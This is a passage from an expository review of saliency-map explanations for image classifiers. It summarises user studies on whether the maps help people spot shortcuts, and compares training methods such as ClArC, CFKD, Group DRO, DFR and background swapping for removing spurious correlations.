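Their main warning for benchmark builders holds despite these limits. A planted fault that stands out, such as an artificial lesion in a brain scan, can make a method look better than it is. They recommend planting features that match the brightness and contrast of their surroundings. Such a benchmark would be fairer but much harder, since the saliency methods in the 2022 study struggled with the least conspicuous shortcut, the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew where it was.

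## Experiments with people who use the maps

A saliency method can score well on a dataset and still not help the people who read its maps. To test whether the maps help, experimenters ask people to judge a classifier with and without them and compare the answers. The best-known experiment of this kind had no separate group without maps.

### The wolf and the husky

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labeled 60 more photographs "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

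The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right, but it mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

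| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, but the missing control group is a bigger problem. The students looked again at ten photographs that included both revealing mistakes, and hearing the same questions again may have suggested that something was wrong. Some might have noticed the snow without any maps. Nobody saw maps of a good classifier, so the maps may have just made people more suspicious of any classifier.

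### The same animals with control groups

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with the controls that the first one lacked (*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*). They asked people to predict the classifier's answers, because someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict even its mistakes.

Each participant studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. They did this three times. One group never saw maps, and another saw maps of what stands out in the picture, computed without the classifier. The team recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed 723 who passed the screening, about 30 per group.

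The first of the three tasks used wolves and huskies, and half of the examples were misclassified, so naming the animal correctly was not enough. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used red foxes and kit foxes, which a standard ImageNet network often confuses.

The table shows each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, so 1 means the maps made no difference. Statistically significant improvements are in bold.

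| Map | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For images of wolves and huskies, people who saw Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted about 82% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62% for people who saw no maps. Maps made without using the classifier didn't help, so the benefit didn't come just from having something extra to look at. This is much better evidence that maps can help people find a shortcut in the background than the 2016 study gave.

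The ranking of methods on the leaves means little, because the significant and non-significant results are almost the same. None of the maps helped on the foxes. That result comes from one pair of species and people who saw only 15 examples, but Colin and colleagues note that earlier work on ImageNet reached the same conclusion.

### Catching a wrong label

Someone who uses a classifier often needs to know whether a particular answer is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested how well 320 lay participants could judge this. The participants saw photographs, each with a ResNet-34 network's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the rest were adversarial images that the network also misclassified.

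One group saw only the confidence score, and each of the other groups also saw one visual aid. Extremal Perturbation is a saliency method that searches for the small area that best preserves the class score. The object detector marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class whose representations in the network were most similar to that of the image being classified. The table shows average accuracy.

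| Visual aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Neither saliency method clearly helped on ImageNet, and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. Since two-thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on the dogs.

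Nguyen and colleagues also left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind of case occurs in the full datasets. On ImageNet, accepting or rejecting labels by a confidence threshold alone was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people who saw any of the three kinds of heatmap did about 6 to 8 points better than the threshold. One of the three kinds came from the object detector and contained no information about the network, so much of the gain may have come from directing attention to the object.

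Eleven machine learning researchers took the same ImageNet test. The five shown Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0% accuracy, and the six shown similar training images averaged 76.7%. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the results don't suggest that experts benefit more from the maps than non-experts do.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), by a different team from SMERF's, reports 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

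Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, no group in their study did the task without explanations, so the maps may not have caused it. Nguyen and colleagues included such a group and found that people accepted more labels when they had an explanation, except with the object detector.

In the main task, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and tried to choose the one for the correct class. The class names were hidden so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

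| Grad-CAM maps | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |

The maps therefore helped people pick the correct class mainly when the network had already picked it. *HIVE* compares these results with guessing, because people who see only a photograph, without class names or maps, have no basis for choosing. *HIVE* can't show whether maps would help people who also know the class names, as most users would. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises other parts of *HIVE*'s design, mainly how it treats methods that compare a photograph with stored image patches.

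The participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would have switched to a classifier without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. So a method's popularity is weak evidence that it helps people make better decisions.

### Why the results depend on the task

A person can notice that a classifier relies on snow just by seeing that the map highlights the background. Predicting its answers for the foxes is harder because, as Colin and colleagues put it, a map shows "where" the network looks but not "what" it finds there. Even a perfectly faithful map might highlight the ears of both species without showing whether the network uses their length, colour or outline.

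They tested this explanation by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions looked more alike. But similarity was high for all the fox maps, so part of this correlation may reflect other differences between the three tasks.

A person needs to know what the right class looks like to catch an error. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The heatmap highlighted the bird, as it would have for a correct label. The similar training images showed the lorikeet's blue and orange pattern, which the photographed bird lacked. Such images were less useful when the correct and predicted dog breeds looked almost the same.

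The testers in the study by Adebayo and colleagues rated whole networks, and participants in the trojan trials only had to recognise a trigger. We can therefore infer little from those results about whether a map would help a doctor decide if a single diagnosis is wrong.

### Practitioners looking for bugs

Developers also have to decide where to look. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues watched 18 machine learning practitioners investigate a classifier for ten species of bird. The researchers had planted several bugs. For example, every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training photographs did.

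Each participant had an hour with a tool that combined SmoothGrad maps with several other kinds of information:

- a table of which species the network confused
- descriptions of what each map highlighted
- counts of how often the network used features such as "cactus" for each species
- notes on how an expert would recognise each bird

Two-thirds of the participants found bugs. The average score was 3.5, with one point for finding a bug and a suitable correction, and half a point for finding only the bug. Some of the bugs came up in a later discussion of specific failures, so the participants may not have found all of them unaided. Three experienced practitioners, whom the team left out of the plotted results, found fewer than two bugs. They didn't want to look for bugs by examining the network's features.

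Participants usually began with the species that the network confused. Unless the researchers prompted them, they rarely considered that the network might classify a species correctly for the wrong reason. The horse classifier had this kind of fault, and a developer who investigates only errors could miss it even with perfect maps.

Participants also misread the maps. Some assumed that whatever a map highlighted on a correctly classified bird must be a sensible feature. Others formed a theory from a few images and didn't check it. The counts made checking easier, because a participant who suspected that the network used the cactus could see how often it did. Single maps were better than the counts for understanding rare mistakes.

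The study had no group without the tool and didn't test the maps separately, so it shows how practitioners work but not how much the maps helped them. Participants also wanted more interactive tools, a topic *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) covers.

Balayn later published matching data. *Biased bird image dataset for the evaluation of explainability methods* (2023) contains photographs of ten species, chosen to have built-in biases, with saliency maps for one network and descriptions of what the maps highlight. *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models* (2023) adds six sets: one of ambulances and vans, one of men and women, and four of lobsters, sharks and trout. The descriptions record what people saw in the maps but don't show whether the network relies on the built-in biases.

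### Choosing which maps to read

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) argues that many tests make saliency maps look too useful because they show people only images that contain the bug. A developer has to find those images first. If a shortcut appears in 2% of a dataset, someone who looks at 20 randomly chosen maps has only a 33% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance would be 99% for the copyright tag, which was on a fifth of the horse pictures.

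Ribeiro and colleagues studied this problem using product reviews instead of images and a program in place of the reader. They added ten meaningless features that predicted the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then made pairs of classifiers whose accuracy was almost equal on the validation data but differed by at least 5% on the test data. The program received explanations for a limited number of reviews, marked any of the meaningless features in them as untrustworthy, and chose the classifier that depended less on those features.

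The simulated reader made better choices with LIME than with a simpler method. It did better still when an algorithm selected reviews that covered many different features, especially when it could use only a few reviews. The team left selecting images this way to future work. A simulated reader takes little effort to use and can show whether explanations contain the necessary evidence. But this one could identify every artificial feature as soon as it appeared, while a person would have to work out which features were suspicious.

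### Whether dataset scores predict usefulness

Three of the studies compared their results with automatic scores. Nguyen and colleagues calculated correlations between people's accuracy on each photograph and three scores based on how well the map matched a box around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. For Grad-CAM on the dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

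These figures probably understate any real relationship. As few as two people judged some of the photographs with a given kind of map, so the accuracy for a single photograph is very noisy. The calculation also included only photographs the network had classified correctly, so it doesn't cover how well people catch the network's errors. But Kim and colleagues also found almost no relationship between three localisation scores for Grad-CAM maps and people's confidence in the predictions, and no meaningful relationship between those scores and people's choices among the four maps.

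Colin and colleagues compared whole methods and found that faithfulness, measured by Deletion, had a weak and possibly negative relationship with usefulness. They warn that pursuing faithfulness may make maps less useful, but their evidence is too limited to support this, because they tested only six methods on three tasks and Deletion is an unreliable measure of faithfulness. The result is a good reason not to choose a method by its Deletion score, but an unfaithful map can still mislead people.

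None of these three comparisons used scores from a dataset with planted faults or synthetic images. Such scores might predict usefulness better, but the ranking on wolves and huskies suggests that they won't always. Grad-CAM came last on CLEVR-XAI but helped people most with the wolves and huskies, probably because a coarse map is good enough to show a snowy background. A benchmark is more likely to predict usefulness if its faults are similar in size and kind to the ones a developer is looking for.

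Better maps can help people in some settings. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) report in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* that their corrected maps improved both people's performance and their opinion of the maps. By contrast, Mohseni and colleagues' ratings measured only how well people thought the maps explained the picture.

Testing usefulness directly can be inexpensive. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one task costs about $50, and one of the *HIVE* studies cost $70 for 50 participants. Recruiting radiologists would cost far more. A developer could use dataset scores to eliminate poor methods, then test the rest on people doing the intended task. The test could include one group that sees no maps and another that sees maps computed without the classifier. If the task is to find faults, the test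 should also include a sound classifier, to check whether the maps lead people to reject it as well.

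## Using annotated images to correct a classifier

Finding a shortcut helps only if the developer can then stop the classifier from relying on it. Collecting images without the shortcut worked in the doctor and nurse example, but a hospital may have no such images. Researchers have therefore tried annotating the images they already have, using masks of the relevant region or labels that record whether the shortcut is present.

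### What average accuracy hides

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs, half of them of horses, and the presence or absence of a copyright tag matches the label in 950 of them. One classifier uses only the tag. Another uses only the animal and is right 90% of the time, with or without a tag.

| Group | Images | Reads only the tag | Reads only the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with a tag | 475 | 100% | 90% |
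| Horse without a tag | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Other animal without a tag | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Other animal with a tag | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All images | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

A developer who compares overall accuracy will choose the classifier that has learned nothing about horses. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%, while the other classifier's is 90%. Some studies also report average group accuracy, which counts every group equally and is 50% for the first classifier and 90% for the other.

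Computing either measure requires knowing which images contain the shortcut. The small groups also need enough images, because one extra mistake lowers accuracy by four percentage points in a group of 25 images and by fifty in a group of two.

### Penalising the map during training

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed adding a term to the training objective that penalises a network for being sensitive to the wrong pixels. An annotator marks the pixels that should not matter. For image $n$ and pixel $d$, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the pixel is marked and 0 otherwise. The loss is

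$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the true class, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\theta_i$ are the network's weights. The first term rewards correct answers and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term squares the gradient at every marked pixel, so it pushes a gradient map towards zero there.

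In a classifier with two inputs, the animal and the tag, and two classes, the gradient at the tag is $w(1-2p)$, where $w$ is the tag's weight and $p$ is the predicted probability of "horse". With $w = 2$ and $p = 0.9$, the penalty is $(-1.6)^2 = 2.56$. Reducing $w$ to 0.5 at the same $p$ lowers the penalty to 0.16. The penalty is zero at $p = 0.5$ whatever the weight, so it has the most effect on confident answers.

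One test used handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner. In training, the shade of the square indicated the digit, and at test time it was random. An ordinary network learned to rely on the shade and did badly on the test images, while the penalised network did almost as well as one trained without any squares.

The penalty only limits how the network responds to small changes to the training images, though. Suppose the tag is always either absent or fully visible, and the network's score is flat near both values but climbs steeply in between. The gradient is then zero on every training image, but the network still classifies images by the tag. Sundararajan and colleagues developed Integrated Gradients because of this same weakness of the gradient, but here training also rewards the network for a flat response.

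When nobody can say in advance which pixels a classifier should ignore, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks, penalising each for using the pixels that earlier ones relied on. An expert then picks the network that relies on pixels that make sense for the task.

### How few annotations are enough

Marking every training image would take a lot of work. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, examined how far a developer can reduce this work on two public collections, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. They used boxes instead of outlines, annotated as few as 1% of the images, and enlarged some boxes to imitate careless annotation. Guidance still improved the maps in these conditions.

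Their preferred objective directly rewards a high score in the energy-based pointing game, which is the share of a map's value that falls inside the box. The map doesn't have to fill the box, so the network can rely on the object without also relying on the background in the corners. An objective that rewards an even map across the box lacks this advantage.

In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, most waterbirds have water behind them. Guidance improved accuracy when the backgrounds changed. This result is more relevant to safety than better localisation on PASCAL VOC, which a network trained to keep its maps inside boxes should achieve whether or not it is safer.

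Singla and Feizi (2021) reduced the work in another way, by asking people about a network's features instead of about each image. To build *Salient ImageNet*, they took units from a late layer of a network and showed workers the images that activated each unit most, with heatmaps. The workers said whether the highlighted area belonged to the object or to something else. Singla and Feizi then used the unit's heatmaps on other images of the class as masks for that feature. The first version covered about 52,000 images from 232 ImageNet classes. However, workers cannot label a shortcut if no unit responds to it.

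In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), Singla, Moayeri and Feizi extended the masks to all 1,000 classes and more than a million images, and used them for training. One approach they tried adds random noise to the area outside the object, which makes that area less useful to the network. Their best networks were 12 points more accurate on images with noise outside the object, and no less accurate on unaltered images. This test resembles the training, so the gain may be smaller when a real background changes.

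### Masks made by other networks

Large vision models can now draw the masks. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses a language model to list visible features of each class, such as a long beak for a bird, and a segmentation model to find them in the images. It then fine-tunes trained networks, mostly vision transformers, on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes.

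If $\Phi_p$ is the saliency map's value at patch $p$, between 0 and 1, and $S$ is the set of patches inside the concept mask, the two terms that guide the map are averages over the patches inside and outside the mask:

$$L_{\text{inside}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{p\in S}\,\log\frac{1}{\Phi_p}, \qquad L_{\text{outside}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{p\notin S}\,\log\frac{1}{1-\Phi_p}$$

A background patch with a value of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the second average, and lowering the value to 0.1 reduces the contribution to 0.11. A third term keeps the network's answers close to what they were. The map comes from AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers.

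The table gives the accuracy of one transformer, ViT-B, before the correction, after it, and after the same training with outlines of whole objects. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that standard ImageNet networks misclassify. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and on varied backgrounds. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
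|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% | 33.8% |
| Object outlines | 80.3% | 24.1% | 41.7% | 36.0% |
| Concept masks | 82.6% | 26.1% | 42.3% | 36.7% |

Most of the improvement on the harder datasets therefore came from having any mask. Concept masks added less than two points over outlines, although they also avoided the small loss on ordinary ImageNet. In a separate experiment, leaving out the term for patches outside the mask cut accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1%. Leaving out the term for patches inside the mask made no difference there, so keeping the map off the background seems to matter more than directing it to a feature such as the beak.

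Across four networks, classes left out of the 1,500 images improved on ImageNet-A by an average of 8.0 points, about as much as the 7.3 points for the classes that were included. The correction evidently taught these networks something more general than what particular objects look like.

With automatic masks, people no longer choose which features a label should depend on. Elisha and colleagues say water can be a legitimate feature for "duck", but water is the shortcut in Waterbirds. They also warn that a general language model may not identify the right features for medical or satellite images, and suggest using lists from experts instead.

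### Corrections that use group labels

Group DRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR) need no masks or saliency maps, only labels saying which group each image belongs to. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO minimises the loss of the group where the network is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss on one image. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gradually gives more weight to those with high losses. A large network can lower the loss on a small group by memorising its images instead of learning to ignore the shortcut. Group DRO therefore also needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights.

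DFR assumes that the network has already learned to recognise the horse but gives the tag too much weight in its last layer. DFR retrains only that layer, using a set with the same number of images from each group. This is quick, but the smallest group limits how large the set can be.

When nobody has recorded the groups, a developer can try to recover them from saliency maps with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the clustering program from the horse study. It compares two maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ by

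$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones, with $\sigma$ setting how quickly it falls. SpRAy treats the maps as points in a network of links, with these similarities as the strength of the links, and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from them to give each map a short list of coordinates. Maps with strong links to each other end up close together. If the maps of some horse pictures highlight the tag and the rest highlight the animal, two clusters should appear, and a person can label each cluster after looking at a few examples.

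The ClArC family (class artifact compensation) uses such labels to find a direction inside the network that represents the shortcut. Let $a$ be the network's activations at some layer and $q$ be 1 for images with the tag and 0 for those without. One version computes

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)}$$

which is simply the average activation with the tag minus the average without it. The calculation uses images from a single class, because otherwise $v$ would also pick up the difference between horses and other animals.

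Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) scales $v$ to length 1 and replaces the activations by

$$h(a) = (I - vv^T)\,a + vv^T z$$

where $z$ is the average activation of images without the tag. Suppose $a = (3, 2)$, with the horse in the first coordinate and the tag in the second, and $z = (1, 0.5)$. With $v = (0, 1)$, the result is $(3, 0.5)$, so the tag has gone and the horse is intact. If the estimated direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the result is $(1.56, 0.08)$, and the correction has removed almost half of the evidence for the horse. A related version, augmentative ClArC, adds the shortcut to every image's activations instead of removing it, then retrains the later layers.

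Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along $v$:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\big(\nabla_a[m \cdot f(a)]\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $f(a)$ contains the class scores and $m$ sets which classes the penalty applies to. This penalty resembles that of Ross and colleagues, but it acts on a direction inside the network rather than on marked pixels. It can therefore deal with a colour cast over a whole image, where a mask would not help.

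### Counterfactual images

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) develops counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which uses counterfactual images instead of saliency maps. A counterfactual image is a realistic copy of a photograph with a small alteration that changes the classifier's answer.

Suppose a network is meant to detect smiles but relies on a watermark that is usually darker in pictures of smiling people. CFKD starts with a face that isn't smiling and uses an image generator to alter it until the network classifies it as smiling. If the generator has only darkened the watermark, a teacher who looks at the altered picture will label it "not smiling", and CFKD adds it to the training set with that label. Pictures of unsmiling people with a dark watermark were rare in the training set,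 so repeating the process weakens the link between the watermark and the label.

The teacher can be a person who knows the subject but nothing about machine learning. Bender and colleagues also decide when to stop by looking at the share of altered images that the teacher accepts as a genuine change of class, so they don't have to rely on validation images that contain the same shortcut. They argue that saliency maps can't show some faults, such as a network's sensitivity to an object's size or to the absence of a feature.

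CFKD makes its own examples, so it can work even when the training data contains no image in which the shortcut points to the wrong class. Group DRO and DFR need such images to correct the classifier.

### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, CFKD, Group DRO and DFR to the same faulty networks. They used five datasets:

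| Dataset | What the label should depend on | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a celebrity is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a celebrity has blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer metastases in a tissue sample | Colour cast from one of two hospitals |
| Follicles | Layers of cells in an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

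The datasets are deliberately small because medical teams often have little data. Each dataset except Follicles comes in two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agrees with the label in 98% of images in each class. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut is split evenly in one class and 98 to 2 in the other. Each rare group, the 2% of a class, has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles has 1,507 images, and its shortcut was already in the data.

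The networks were ResNet-18s trained from random weights. Before correction, they reached 77.5% to 99% accuracy on the validation images, but their worst-group accuracy on the test images was below 13% in five of the nine cases.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Cells with two figures give the result with true group labels first, then the result with labels from SpRAy. Cells have one figure where SpRAy's labels were too poor to use, or for CFKD, which needs no group labels.

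| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 / 75.2 | 37.3 / 39.7 | 50.3 / 49.0 | 4.8 / 5.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 / 73.8 | 63.0 / 32.2 | 58.8 / 56.0 | 50.0 / 45.2 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 / 12.6 | 27.6 / 34.6 | 4.8 / 40.8 | 34.1 / 18.8 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
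| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 / 34.7 | 65.3 / 32.2 | 75.6 / 38.6 | 60.5 / 57.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 / 45.8 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 59.3 | 70.8 / 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the methods based on explanations generally did better and that CFKD was the most consistent. CFKD was best in six of the nine cases by average group accuracy, their main measure, and in four by worst-group accuracy. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, it lowered worst-group accuracy. Averaged over the nine cases with true labels, worst-group accuracy was 63% for CFKD, 61% for RR-ClArC, 48% for both Group DRO and P-ClArC, 36% for DFR and 22% without correction. On these figures, a developer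 with good group labels would have little reason to prefer CFKD to RR-ClArC.

Even those averages are unreliable, and differences of ten or twenty points in a single row mean little. On the symmetric squares, replacing the true labels with SpRAy's almost perfect ones raised RR-ClArC's result from 53.6% to 75.2%. On the symmetric smiles, Group DRO's result rose from 4.8% to 40.8% with labels much worse than the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings mainly to the validation set, where a rare group of two images determines which version of a network is kept.

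Both of them also co-wrote the 2025 paper on CFKD, so this is not an independent test of the method. The set-up favoured CFKD in one respect, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert who rarely makes mistakes. DFR was at a disadvantage, as the study acknowledges. Its inventors recommend retraining on images that the network hasn't seen, but the study had none to spare. Most of the networks already classified the 32 retraining images perfectly, so the last layer had almost no errors to learn from and hardly changed. DFR did best on Follicles, where it had 372 images.

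SpRAy, which finds groups from saliency maps, had discouraging results and worked reliably only on the squares. On the symmetric smiles, it placed 30 pictures in the group of people who weren't smiling but had a dark watermark, and only a fifth of them belonged there. On the blond celebrities, it sorted pictures by background colour instead of gender, and on Camelyon17 it picked out a few images with a black bar across them. The background colours and black bars may be real, unplanned shortcuts, but finding them didn't help to correct the intended ones.

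Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

### Changing the background

If a classifier relies wrongly on the background, a developer can swap backgrounds without using a saliency map. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) used 287 images from Waterbirds to train a small network to separate birds from backgrounds. Annotators only had to mark squares on a coarse grid. The method cuts out each bird, fills the hole and pastes the bird onto a random background from another image. The final classifier trains on these composite images, where the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

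The experiment also shows how much the standard methods depend on having some images that break the pattern. In a second test, Roder and Schweighofer removed all 184 images of landbirds on water and all 56 images of waterbirds on land from the training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs, for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | With the rare groups | Without them |
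|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Earlier method with exact outlines (Chang and colleagues) | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | Over 92% | About 92% |

DFR did very well when its data included the rare groups, but worse than ordinary training when it didn't. Its poor results in the 2026 comparison are therefore probably due to the scarce data and the lack of fresh images, and are weak evidence of how it would do on a larger dataset.

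Background swapping still works well when the masks are too large, but accuracy falls sharply when they miss parts of the bird. Those parts stay in the background and end up behind another species, which probably confuses the classifier. The choice of fill matters much less than it does in deletion tests. Filling the hole with the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points compared with using a network to paint in a plausible background.

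The method can't remove a shortcut that lies on the object itself, and it doesn't apply to shortcuts like a colour cast or a person's gender. But it corrects for backgrounds better than several much more elaborate methods do. It is also still needed now that general-purpose models are available. On the same test images, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 31.5% and Qwen3-VL's was 70.6%, even though the team had told Qwen3-VL to ignore the background.

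### Letting the network choose its own mask

*AIM*, a method from Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), needs only the ordinary image labels. At several stages, a small added network selects which positions in the feature grid to keep, and the classifier uses only those. An extra loss term, $(r-\tau)^2$, pushes the share of positions kept, $r$, towards a target $\tau$, such as 25% or 35%. This limit is meant to make the network keep the most dependable features.

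The next table gives worst-group accuracy and the energy-based pointing game score of the network's Grad-CAM maps for two versions of Waterbirds, in which the background matches the bird in 95% or 100% of the training images. "Deep" and "shallow" refer to how far back towards the input the masks extend. Shallow features have finer detail.

| Network | 95%: accuracy | 95%: map score | 100%: accuracy | 100%: map score |
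|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 81.6% | 68.3 | 39.6% | 57.2 |
| AIM, shallow, keeps 25% | 91.2% | 77.1 | 73.6% | 60.1 |
| AIM, shallow, keeps 35% | 90.7% | 63.0 | 77.1% | 57.2 |
| AIM, deep, keeps 25% | 92.7% | 75.0 | 74.0% | 58.0 |
| AIM, deep, keeps 35% | 92.3% | 71.7 | 78.1% | 68.5 |

The gains in accuracy are large for a method that uses no annotation of the birds. The map scores don't follow these gains closely, so someone who judged the corrections by their maps would have rejected one that improved accuracy. In the third row, accuracy on the 95% version rose by nine points while the maps moved off the bird, and accuracy on the 100% version almost doubled while the map score stayed the same.

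Alshami and colleagues say the masks directly show what causes the answer. This claim needs some caution because each position deep in a convolutional network draws on a much wider area of the image, so a feature on the bird may still carry information about the water around it. The method might also fail on the horse pictures, because a small tag that perfectly predicts the label fits easily into 25% of the image, and nothing in the training would make the network ignore it.

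### Resistance to adversarial perturbations

All of these results concern distribution shift. That includes the results on ImageNet-A, because its images are unperturbed, although its creators call them "natural adversarial examples".

Researchers had noticed that networks trained to resist computed perturbations have clearer gradient maps, as Shah and colleagues later found on BlockMNIST. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to explain this. They measured the alignment between an image $x$ and the gradient of the network's score $f$:

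$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

For a linear classifier $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$ that decides by the sign of the score, the gradient is $w$, so the alignment is $\alpha(x) = |\langle w,x\rangle|/\|w\|$. This equals the classifier's robustness at $x$, which is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, or the size of the smallest change that can flip the answer. Etmann and colleagues found that alignment and robustness still tend to rise together in neural networks, but less closely because the networks aren't linear.

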